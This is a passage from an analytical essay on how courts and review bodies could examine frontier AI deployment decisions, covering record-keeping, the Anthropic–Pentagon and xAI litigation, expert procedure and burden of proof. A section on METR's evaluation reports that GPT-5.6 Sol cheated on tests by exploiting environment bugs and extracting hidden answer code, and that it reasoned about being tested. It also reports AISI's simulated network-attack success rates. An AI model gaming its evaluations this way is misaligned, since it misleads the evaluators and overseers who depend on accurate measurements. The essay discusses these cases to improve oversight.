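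The last two items in the table are partly a matter of safety culture. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on the nuclear industry to recommend that AI developers document how they traded one risk against another and why. A signature makes a particular person answerable for that choice.

Requiring a record can create a lot of paperwork, which is the obvious objection to it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent American air-quality rule that took three years to change a single number, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Part of the problem is defensive documentation, written because someone may sue. But a careful developer already produces nearly everything in the table, so the extra work is mostly in keeping and indexing it. The developer should also lodge a sealed copy with the review body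 on the day it decides, so that nobody can add better reasons later.

### When the model changes during review

By the time of a hearing, users may have a different model from the one in the record. The simplest solution is to judge the original decision on the original version, and to consider the current version only when choosing a remedy. For example, the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June was a strong argument for lifting the export controls, but it was not evidence of whether the original launch had been safe.

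For this to work, the developer has to keep the old version in working order, with its filters and tools. It can store the model on its own secure servers and give the reviewer a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the files. If anyone alters the files, the code no longer matches.

Small updates need only a log entry. A larger update should count as a new decision with its own record, for instance if it weakens a safeguard, gives the model new tools or clearly improves a disputed ability. Caputo suggests a similar rule for government agencies that use AI, a "material-model-change trigger" that specifies when an update needs fresh procedure. The reviewer should still finish the original case. Otherwise, a developer could escape review by updating the model just before the hearing.

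New reasons for a decision need the same care as new versions. In a 2020 case about ending protection for immigrants who had arrived as children, the Supreme Court held that an agency that had given inadequate reasons could either explain them more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, following the necessary procedure again. The agency couldn't present new reasons as if they had been the original ones.

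### Anthropic v. Department of War

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an unusually clear example of a judge comparing official claims about a frontier model with documents from the time, although the dispute was about government purchasing rather than a product launch. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began. The Pentagon had been using Claude under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits.

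On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might help an adversary sabotage military systems. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

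The reasons were in a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic. The company first saw it when the government filed it in court later that month. Michael wrote that Anthropic could use "privileged access" to corrupt its models, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. Judge Rita Lin found nothing else in the record to support the claim about access. An Anthropic executive swore that the company couldn't reach or alter a model once it was running on classified systems. Michael didn't dispute this in his reply, and the government's lawyer said he didn't know of any way the company could do so.

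Other documents also fitted the official account poorly. Michael had just called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed its chief executive about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A week earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to force Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security.

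The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also examined what was missing from the record. The statute required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees that stated the conclusion without discussion, although the department could simply have stopped using Claude. The regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it was written by Michael, whose job was research and engineering. All the supporting papers dated from 2 and 3 March, after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. Judge Lin inferred that officials had produced them to justify a decision already made.

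Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March. Her accompanying order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

Judge Lin first held that the record didn't support the claim about access, and only then mentioned Anthropic's sworn statements, "if extra-record evidence could be considered". Under Camp v. Pitts, a challenger normally can't win with evidence the official never saw. That rule would have been harsh here, since Anthropic had had no chance to show the department anything. In *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, thezvi reports Michael's objection that nobody had cross-examined the company's witnesses. Although that is a weakness of deciding a case on paper, the government could have filed contrary evidence, but it left the central statements unanswered.

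In August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the full record "slim". The government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was relying on a lack of "trust" in Anthropic. The judge held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that the designation broke the statute and was arbitrary.

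Hegseth had made a second designation under another statute, and challenges to that one go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) told that court that it received the determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a military conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, while the case was pending. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that both sides agreed the court could still decide the case, though Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner.

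On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough, even without a bad motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version after deployment. The majority relied instead on the company's control of training, the updates it could in theory push, and past refusals that it had since fixed. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as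 supply chain risk*).

The evidence about remote access therefore helped Anthropic much more in California than in Washington. Under Chenery, a court can uphold a decision after rejecting one of the official's reasons if the official also gave another that is sufficient alone, and a broadly worded statute makes a sufficient reason easier to find. A good record can show that an official's claim is false, but the challenger still loses if the decision doesn't legally depend on that claim.

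On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The second designation stays in force until a court or the department changes it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that Judge Lin's permanent injunction in California stood and that nothing further had happened there. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but the final judgment has probably superseded that appeal.

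### xAI v. Bonta

The Pentagon lost in California partly because the evidence contradicted a specific claim it had made. xAI's claims, by contrast, were too general to test. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted work. In December 2025 xAI sued, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025), and asked for an interim order to stop enforcement.

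In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. xAI had argued, among other things, that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation, so it had to show that the information was a trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he accepted xAI's standing but found this claim too abstract. According to a commentary on Mondaq, he agreed that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" and hadn't shown how its own data differed from its competitors'.

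The commentary suggests that xAI's case was also hurt because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, but their willingness to publish doesn't prove that xAI had nothing to lose by doing the same. xAI could have asked to file details of what it stood to lose under seal, so that only the judge and the state's lawyers saw them. The ruling leaves xAI free to make a more specific case later.

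xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit and argued that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", in words quoted by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The appeal was pending in July, when CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that SpaceXAI wants the judges to review its free-speech claim under strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Judge Bernal applied an intermediate test, and California wants a more lenient one. A broad ruling for the company could endanger laws that require developers to publish safety information, including California's frontier AI act. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups supporting California, thinks the company's chance of winning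 is "probably pretty low". A law that required developers to file records confidentially with a review body might be easier to defend, since xAI's trade-secret complaint is about publication.

### Handling confidential material

A deployment record may contain trade secrets, instructions for making a pathogen, unrepaired flaws in other people's software and classified test results, but most of it does not necessarily have to be secret. In the California case about the Pentagon, the government invoked national security but filed all its evidence publicly, except for one vendor's proprietary report. A developer that wants to withhold something should have to identify the passage, explain who could exploit it and say why a summary would not be enough. Some passages can be safely released later, such as the description of a software flaw once its owner has repaired it, but instructions for making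 a pathogen are never safe to release.

A protective order lets the other side's lawyers and experts read secret documents if they use them only for the case. The strictest kind excludes the client, so a lawyer who reads a surprising claim about a test can't ask the client whether it is plausible. Experts are also hard to find in frontier AI, because many people who understand the tests work for a rival developer or may want to. A review body could keep a list of approved experts who agree not to join a competitor for a year, though some good ones would decline.

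In a closed session, the judge excludes the press and the public while the parties discuss the secret material. This is fair to the parties, but nobody else can check the ruling, and later litigants may not know what it covers. Sometimes the judge hears only the government, so the challenger can't contest the evidence and a mistake in it may go unnoticed.

British courts reduce that danger with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. Once they have seen it, they generally can't speak to that party about the case without permission. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under severe restrictions on their movements must at least be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. The same minimum would make sense for reviews of AI deployment. Anthropic's staff explained why the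 claim about remote access was wrong, and a cleared lawyer without an engineer might have missed the error.

A public summary is the least burdensome option for the developer, but its author can leave out whatever is awkward. An independent evaluator should therefore compare the summary with the full record and confirm that it includes the failed tests and the main uncertainties. American law already requires something similar in certain national security cases. After the Treasury froze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon, the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have looked for ways to share the substance of its classified evidence, such as an unclassified summary or access for a cleared lawyer. The charity gained little, because the court decided that doing so would not have changed the result.

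### Deferring to an audited dossier

Caputo, a law professor, proposes that when government agencies use AI to make or support their own decisions, judges defer more to the decisions backed by an audited record. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of every AI system it used in a decision. A court would then check whether the agency had properly audited the system for quality, fairness and accuracy, and would no longer defer to the agency simply because of its expertise. An agency could often reuse one audit across many decisions, so Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the volume and complexity of what agencies do.

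The same idea is harder to apply to a developer's decision to release a frontier model, although it would give judges a manageable question and developers a reason to keep complete records. An agency that uses AI to sort benefit claims can compare the system's answers with thousands of correct ones, but an auditor of a frontier model is often looking for a rare disaster that has never happened. Caputo's audits would also follow set standards, and the standards for testing frontier models are still changing. Finally, a developer has a commercial interest in the result and may choose and pay its own auditor, whereas an agency answers to elected officials for its mistakes.

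An audit can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance coexisting with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear oversight before the 2011 Fukushima accident. A dossier with every item in the table could conceal the same habit if the auditor checked only that the items were there.

A narrower form of the idea might still work for frontier models. A reviewer could give extra weight only to the findings the auditor had tested directly, and only if someone other than the developer had chosen the auditor. The auditor would also need to see the discarded runs. If an auditor had repeated a developer's cyberattack tests but only read the results of its biological tests, the reviewer would trust the first set more and examine the second as closely as if there had been no audit. In the United States, a legislature would probably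 have to authorise even this, because the usual reasons for deferring to an agency don't apply to a private company.

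## Settling technical disputes

Even with a good record of which tests a developer ran and what happened in them, two competent experts can disagree about whether the model is safe, and few judges have the training to tell which of them is right. Better experts help, but a review body can usually make more progress by first breaking the dispute into smaller questions and working out which ones evidence can answer.

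### From "unsafe" to a specific claim

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants a hearing only to challengers who first submit at least one specific claim backed by facts or expert opinion. The NRC's *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions* calls such a claim a "contention", which can concern law or fact. The claim must also be material, meaning that it bears on a finding the commission must make before it can act on the application. The U.S. Court of Appeals, in *Beyond Nuclear v NRC* (2024), adds that the challenger must show a genuine dispute on the point.

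The commission kept this test when it revised its hearing rules in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), challengers must now also name the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether the application omits something or covers it inadequately.

The difference between omission and inadequacy mattered when the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey applied to renew its licence. Local groups were worried about corrosion in the steel shell around the reactor. According to *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, they had 60 days from September 2005 to file their contentions. They first complained that the operator's plan left out regular measurements of the shell's thickness. The operator promised some measurements, which settled that complaint, and the groups then argued that these would be too infrequent.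 A licensing board rejected the second claim in December 2007. The groups lost, but they had already obtained a commitment to measure the shell, which a general complaint about an ageing reactor would probably not have produced.

The commission adopted the strict version of the rule because hearings had become very long. The NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards* reports that reactors entering the licensing process in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to start commercial operation. By 1981, those that had entered in 1970 were expected to take more than 12 years. Hearings were only one cause of the delay, but members of Congress and some of the commission's staff blamed them for part of it.

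The rule disadvantages challengers, who need supporting facts before they have any right to demand the applicant's internal documents. The NRC accepts a new contention later if it relies on materially different, previously unavailable information. An AI board would need the same exception, since people often discover ways around a model's safeguards during a case.

A complaint that a model is "unsafe because it can hack" would fail the NRC's test. Suppose instead that the developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can take over a company network without human help. The developer reports in the system card that the model failed to do so in ten runs, but an outside evaluator who gave the model more computing time got three successes. The challenger can now name the requirement, the inadequate test and the evidence against it. If the challenger is right, the developer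 should have added safeguards, so the point is material.

### Measurement, prediction and acceptable risk

Even a specific claim can mix questions that need different kinds of answer. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network with given tools and computing time. Saying whether criminals would use it to break into real hospitals next year requires a prediction, and deciding whether that chance is low enough to justify a release requires a judgement about acceptable risk.

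More testing can settle a dispute about measurement and narrow one about prediction. It can't determine how much risk to accept, so a legislature, or a developer in its published framework, has to set that threshold. Experts who seem to contradict each other may agree about the measurement but disagree about the prediction. For example, one may expect most hospitals to notice an intruder in their computer systems, while the other doubts this after seeing how hospitals run those systems.

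### One model, three scores

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran into a scoring problem in June when it tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can keep running.

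The model cheated a lot. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | What the score assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
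| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | A rule-breaking attempt is no evidence that the model can do the task properly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are typical |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Any route to the answer counts |

Anyone with the transcripts can check what the model did in each attempt. Deciding whether an attempt was cheating takes some judgement, but two people who apply METR's definition to the same transcript should mostly agree. A reviewer could test this by having them label a sample separately. How to score the cheating is a choice, and no further test could show that any one of the three numbers is correct.

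The right choice depends on the legal question. If the question is whether the model can do several hours of programming as instructed, cheating should count as failure. If it is whether the model might get around restrictions, the cheating itself is important evidence, and METR detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Even then, counting it as success would exaggerate the model's ability, because real work seldom comes with a hidden answer. Leaving out the cheating is probably the worst option, even though it looks neutral, because doing so removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and a model may be most likely to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise do.

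A tribunal could therefore find that the horizon was about 11 hours under METR's standard rule, with a wide margin of error. It should not adopt 71 hours as a compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest score puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both. A law that applied only to the most capable models could cover or exempt GPT-5.6 Sol depending on the scoring rule, so lawmakers or the review body should set that rule before anyone sees the results.

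METR also concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This conclusion is a prediction, so a challenger could dispute it while accepting every number in the table.

### Three successes in ten, then six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and got through 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version saved later in the model's development completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

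It is tempting to conclude that the model became twice as good. But ten runs leave a lot to chance, and a 95% confidence interval gives an idea of how much. The exact method finds the lowest and highest success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten, the limits are the rates at which

P(3 or more successes) = 0.025, which gives about 7%, and

P(3 or fewer successes) = 0.025, which gives about 65%.

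The same calculation for six successes gives about 26% to 88%. Both calculations assume that the runs were independent and had the same chance of success.

The two intervals overlap a lot, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is better. If the checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. These two results therefore can't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. But AISI also found that the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one had never completed it. A tribunal could reasonably accept from all of this evidence together that the model had improved.

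To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, a tester would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint. Whether that is worth doing depends on the legal threshold. If extra safeguards apply once a model succeeds in half its attempts, ten runs are too few, since 50% lies inside both intervals. If they apply once a persistent attacker could succeed at all, the tribunal already has its answer. Even at a success rate of 6.7%, the bottom of the earlier checkpoint's interval, an attacker who tried ten times would have a chance of

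1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.50

of getting through at least once, provided that nobody stopped the attempts.

A tribunal should not treat the 30% or 60% success rate in AISI's test as the chance of a successful attack on a real company. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The simulation had no active defenders, though a real company might, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test may also have understated what the model can do, because AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and expects that the model would do better with a higher cap. The confidence intervals reflect only random variation between runs, not these differences from real conditions.

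### The court that never sat

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an institution for settling technical disputes, which came to be called the science court. In 1976 a presidential advisory task force he led designed a trial version. An advocate for each side would list factual claims, and the other side would accept or dispute each one. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields would hear evidence and cross-examination on the disputed claims, then publish its findings without recommending policy.

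Secretary of Commerce Elliot Richardson favored testing the plan, and supporters and critics debated it at a conference that September. Critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the politics, and they feared that a verdict would carry more authority than the science behind it deserved. President Ford lost the election two months later, and no federal agency ever tested the plan.

Minnesota came closest to holding a science court. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered one to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. He meant it to cover health and safety, but the farmers also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

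A science court would have the same difficulty with some AI disputes. If a panel found a low escape rate in tests, the nonprofits suing five developers in San Francisco would probably still demand a freeze. Kantrowitz's exchange of written claims is still worth copying, because it takes little effort and shows early whether the parties disagree about a fact or about something else.

### The aspartame board

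The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held something like a science court over the sweetener aspartame, which it approved in 1974. John Olney, a brain researcher, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. The agency suspended its approval in 1975 after it began to doubt the quality of the manufacturer's studies. The objectors agreed to a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of independent scientists, instead of a formal hearing before a judge.

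The board's three members were the neuroanatomist Walle Nauta, the pathologist Peter Lampert and the nutrition scientist Vernon Young. The FDA asked them whether aspartame could contribute to brain damage, intellectual disability or hormonal problems, whether it might cause brain tumours in rats, and whether, given the answers, the agency should allow it in food.

After a three-day hearing early in 1980, the board took about eight months to decide. It found that aspartame would not increase the risk of brain damage, but that the rat studies had not ruled out tumours. It therefore recommended withdrawing approval until someone had done better studies. In July 1981 the new FDA commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board and approved aspartame. He thought the board had misjudged how often such rats develop brain tumours without aspartame, and he cited a new Japanese study as further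 support.

Hayes was entitled to do this, because the board's ruling was only an initial decision that the commissioner could review. He may also have been right about the tumours in the rats. But the reversal gave the objectors the impression that the agency had consulted independent scientists and then ignored them. The third question made this worse, because it asked the board whether to allow the product, so a disagreement over tumour rates would also be an open conflict over approval. The FDA might have done better to ask the board for findings about the tumours and how certain those findings were, and to leave the approval decision to the commissioner, who would have had to answer each finding.

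The process took almost seven years from the first objections. The FDA seems to have used such a board only once more, for the contraceptive Depo-Provera.

### Judges with technical training

The NRC's licensing boards normally have three members, one qualified to run legal proceedings and two with technical backgrounds. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the agency explained that it prefers these boards because they are independent, have both types of expertise and can work on hearings full-time. The Oyster Creek board could follow an argument about the thickness of a steel shell without having to learn engineering from the two sides' witnesses.

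The boards' hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Under the new rules, the commission expects most cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest to take less than six. Part of the time saved comes from starting a hearing as soon as the board accepts a contention. Previously, hearings generally didn't start until the commission's staff had finished their own technical review.

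Six months is still far too long for a frontier model. An AI board would have to hear most cases within days or weeks, which is plausible only if its members already know the tests. But technical members, unlike ordinary judges, may decide a case on knowledge that neither side has had a chance to challenge. A board can reduce this risk by telling the parties about any technical assumption of its own and inviting them to respond before it rules.

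### Experts for a court that has none

A court without technical members can appoint its own expert. US federal judges have this power but rarely use it. In a survey from the early 1990s, only about one in five had ever appointed one.

The best-known example of a court appointing its own experts comes from the thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two years later they reported that they had found no good evidence of a link. Lawyers for both sides questioned them on video so that courts around the country could use the testimony. The panel reportedly cost about $800,000, which was probably good value for thousands of cases, but such a slow and expensive process would be a poor way to decide whether a single model should launch next month.

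Joint sessions are quicker. Australian courts developed them, and English courts have adopted them. The two sides' experts first meet without the lawyers and list the points on which they agree and disagree. They then give evidence together, and the judge takes them through the list while they question each other. Peter McClellan, an Australian judge who promoted the method, wrote that evidence can take half the usual time, and sometimes only a fifth.

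This method would have suited the METR dispute. Two experts with the same transcripts could probably have agreed within a day that the model had cheated, that METR's number depended on the scoring, and that they disagreed about which score to use for the legal question. The method works less well if one expert is more fluent or senior than the other, since the judge may mistake confidence for knowledge.

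### Testing the model again

If the parties disagree about a measurement, someone can often repeat it. In British food law, for example, an inspector who takes a sample for analysis normally divides it into three parts. The authority tests one, the business can test another, and if the results conflict, the Government Chemist, a public referee, tests the third.

A neutral tester could do the same with a preserved copy of a model. The parties would first agree on the checkpoint and its safeguards, the tools, the token budget, the number of runs, what counts as success or as cheating, and acceptable reasons for discarding a run. Each side would also state in advance which result would change its position. If a party can't name one, it probably objects to something other than the measurement.

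The runs may be fairly cheap. Fifty runs of each of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, would use up to 10 billion tokens and cost up to $50,000 at an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens. A tester could do many runs at once and finish in days. If the test was in the model's training data, the tester may need to build a new one, which would take much longer.

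Repeating a flawed test doesn't fix it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment it was in. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and fifty more runs would then measure its behaviour under test more precisely without showing how it behaves outside tests. The protocol should therefore include some evidence from real use, such as monitoring logs from the developer's own staff.

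### Contests, values and conflicts of interest

Lawyers look for experts who will state their side's case firmly, and an expert who keeps saying "it depends" is less likely to be hired again. An adversarial hearing can therefore make a field look more divided than it is. Joint statements and court-appointed experts both help. But an adversarial hearing, unlike a friendly panel, gives each side a reason to look for test runs that the other side discarded. Panel members may also share a blind spot if they all trained in the same few laboratories. It seems best to let the parties attack the evidence and have someone else summarise which findings remain credible.

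The critics of the science court were right that facts and values don't separate cleanly. The choices of what AISI would simulate and how many tokens the model could use each reflect a view about which dangers matter. The physicist Alvin Weinberg also argued in 1972 that some questions sound scientific but that science can't answer them in practice. For example, confirming the predicted genetic effect of a very small dose of radiation would take about eight billion mice. Similarly, to show with 95% confidence that an AI model fails in fewer than one run in ten million, a tester would need about 30 million runs without a failure.

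Even without a clean separation, a review body can require every finding to include its assumptions and how the answer changes under different ones, as METR did with its three scores. It can also state that the chance of a very rare disaster is an estimate that no test has confirmed. The decision then depends on the legal question of who bears the uncertainty.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because many of the relevant experts work for the developers or depend on their cooperation. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation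 as robust oversight. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A rule against all ties would exclude many of the people who understand the tests best, and it would be hard to enforce. One of Judge Pointer's four scientists turned out to have had financial dealings with implant manufacturers over other matters, and the judge kept him on. A more workable rule would let experts with ties explain the tests and answer questions after disclosing those ties, but allow only people without recent ties to the developer or its rivals to make the findings. Choosing judges from neighbouring fields, as Kantrowitz preferred, would help. A statistician who has never worked on AI can tell a tribunal whether ten runs are enough, and a hospital's security chief may know more than any AI researcher about whether the hospital would notice an attack. A developer should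 also have no veto over a report that a review body has ordered, though it could ask the body to keep particular passages secret.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the parties disagree about and how soon they need an answer.

| Method | Time | Known cost | Use it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of written claims | Days | Small | Always, as the first step |
| Neutral retest | Days to weeks with an existing test | Mainly computing | The parties dispute a result, and a preserved model can settle it |
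| Joint expert session | A day or two, plus preparation | Less hearing time than separate witnesses | Experts accept the data but interpret it differently |
| Court-appointed expert | Two years for the implant panel | About $800,000 for that panel | An ordinary court faces an unfamiliar question, ideally one that affects many cases |
| Board with technical members | About six to 13.5 months under the NRC's new targets | A permanent staff | Similar disputes keep coming back |
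| Scientific inquiry panel | Eight months from hearing to decision for aspartame | No figure known | The answer depends on a large, disputed body of research and can wait |

If the danger may be only days away, even a retest could take too long. The body would then have to act on the existing record and order the retest to run while a temporary restriction is in force. If the exchange of claims shows that both sides accept the measurements and roughly the same prediction, the body should stop hearing experts. The remaining dispute is about how much risk is acceptable, and more testimony about success rates would only delay that decision.

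## Setting the burden of proof and the depth of review

A technical hearing will often leave some doubt about whether a model is dangerous. The outcome then depends on three legal choices that are easy to confuse: which side must prove its case, how convincing the proof must be, and how far the reviewer defers to whoever made the decision.

### How the choices differ

Suppose the Commerce Department halts a model because it believes the model can take over a company network without human help. After hearing the experts, a judge thinks this is 60% likely.

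If the government has the burden of proof under the ordinary civil standard, it wins, because its claim is more likely true than not. Some American laws instead require "clear and convincing" proof. That phrase has no official number, but if it means 75%, the government loses. If the developer had to prove to the same standard that the model can't do this, it would lose too, because the judge thinks that only 40% likely. The burden matters under the ordinary standard only when the evidence is almost evenly balanced, but under a 75% standard it decides every case in which the judge's estimate is between 25% and 75%. Many disputes about frontier models will probably fall in that range.

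A judge who defers to the department decides only whether its conclusion was reasonable, and so might uphold the halt even while thinking the claim just 40% likely to be true.

What a party has to prove is a separate question. A law may require proof that harm is likely, or only that there is a serious risk of it. The chance of harm also differs from how sure an official is of that chance. For example, an official can be 90% sure that a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster.

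The burden of proof and the depth of review can also reinforce each other. In FDA v. Wages and White Lion (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids had to show the Food and Drug Administration that selling them would be appropriate for protecting public health. The agency decided they had not shown this and refused permission, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the refusal under a deferential test. The companies therefore had to persuade the agency first and then show that its refusal was unreasonable. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would instead bear the burden of proof and apparently receive no deference.

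### How closely a court looks

American courts usually set aside an agency's decision only if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), known as State Farm. In 1977 the government had ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seat belts, and it expected 60% of cars to have airbags. By 1981 the carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and most of those belts would be easy to detach permanently. The road safety agency decided that the rule might do little good for its cost of about $1 billion, and dropped it.

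The Court explained that a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by a difference of opinion. All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed this test by never considering requiring airbags alone, even though it still believed airbags worked.

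The justices split five to four over the belts. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, but the agency thought the results might not apply to other drivers, because the owners had chosen these cars and the cars would not start unless the belt was fastened. The majority accepted that the agency was the right body to judge this, but found that it had overlooked inertia, since an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. The majority held that an agency may base a decision on serious uncertainty, but can't just recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it isn't looking for more. The four dissenters thought the agency had explained enough.

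An official who relied on a simulated cyberattack would probably get similar latitude in judging how well the simulation predicts real attacks. The D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court in Washington, was equally tolerant of toxicity tests on living organisms. Organisms vary, much as a model's behaviour varies between runs, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken statistical precautions, and the court rejected the complaint that it should have done more. However, an official who halted a whole model because of its hacking ability, without considering whether to disable only its cyber tools, would repeat the airbag mistake.

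When reviewing formal hearings, and under some other statutes, courts ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion after considering the evidence against it. On questions of fact, many judges see little difference between this and the arbitrary-and-capricious test, but some apply the substantial-evidence test strictly. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all asbestos products. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban for lack of substantial evidence, partly because the agency had not properly evaluated milder measures.

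A reviewer who makes a fresh decision on the merits does not defer to the original decision-maker. This kind of review suits a board with technical members better than an ordinary judge.

American courts developed these tests for public agencies. The courts also defer to company directors when shareholders complain that a decision was foolish, but not when an injured person claims that the company was negligent. A legislature that lets a review board examine developers' decisions would therefore have to choose the degree of deference itself, and it has less reason to defer to a company than to an agency.

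### What Loper Bright changed

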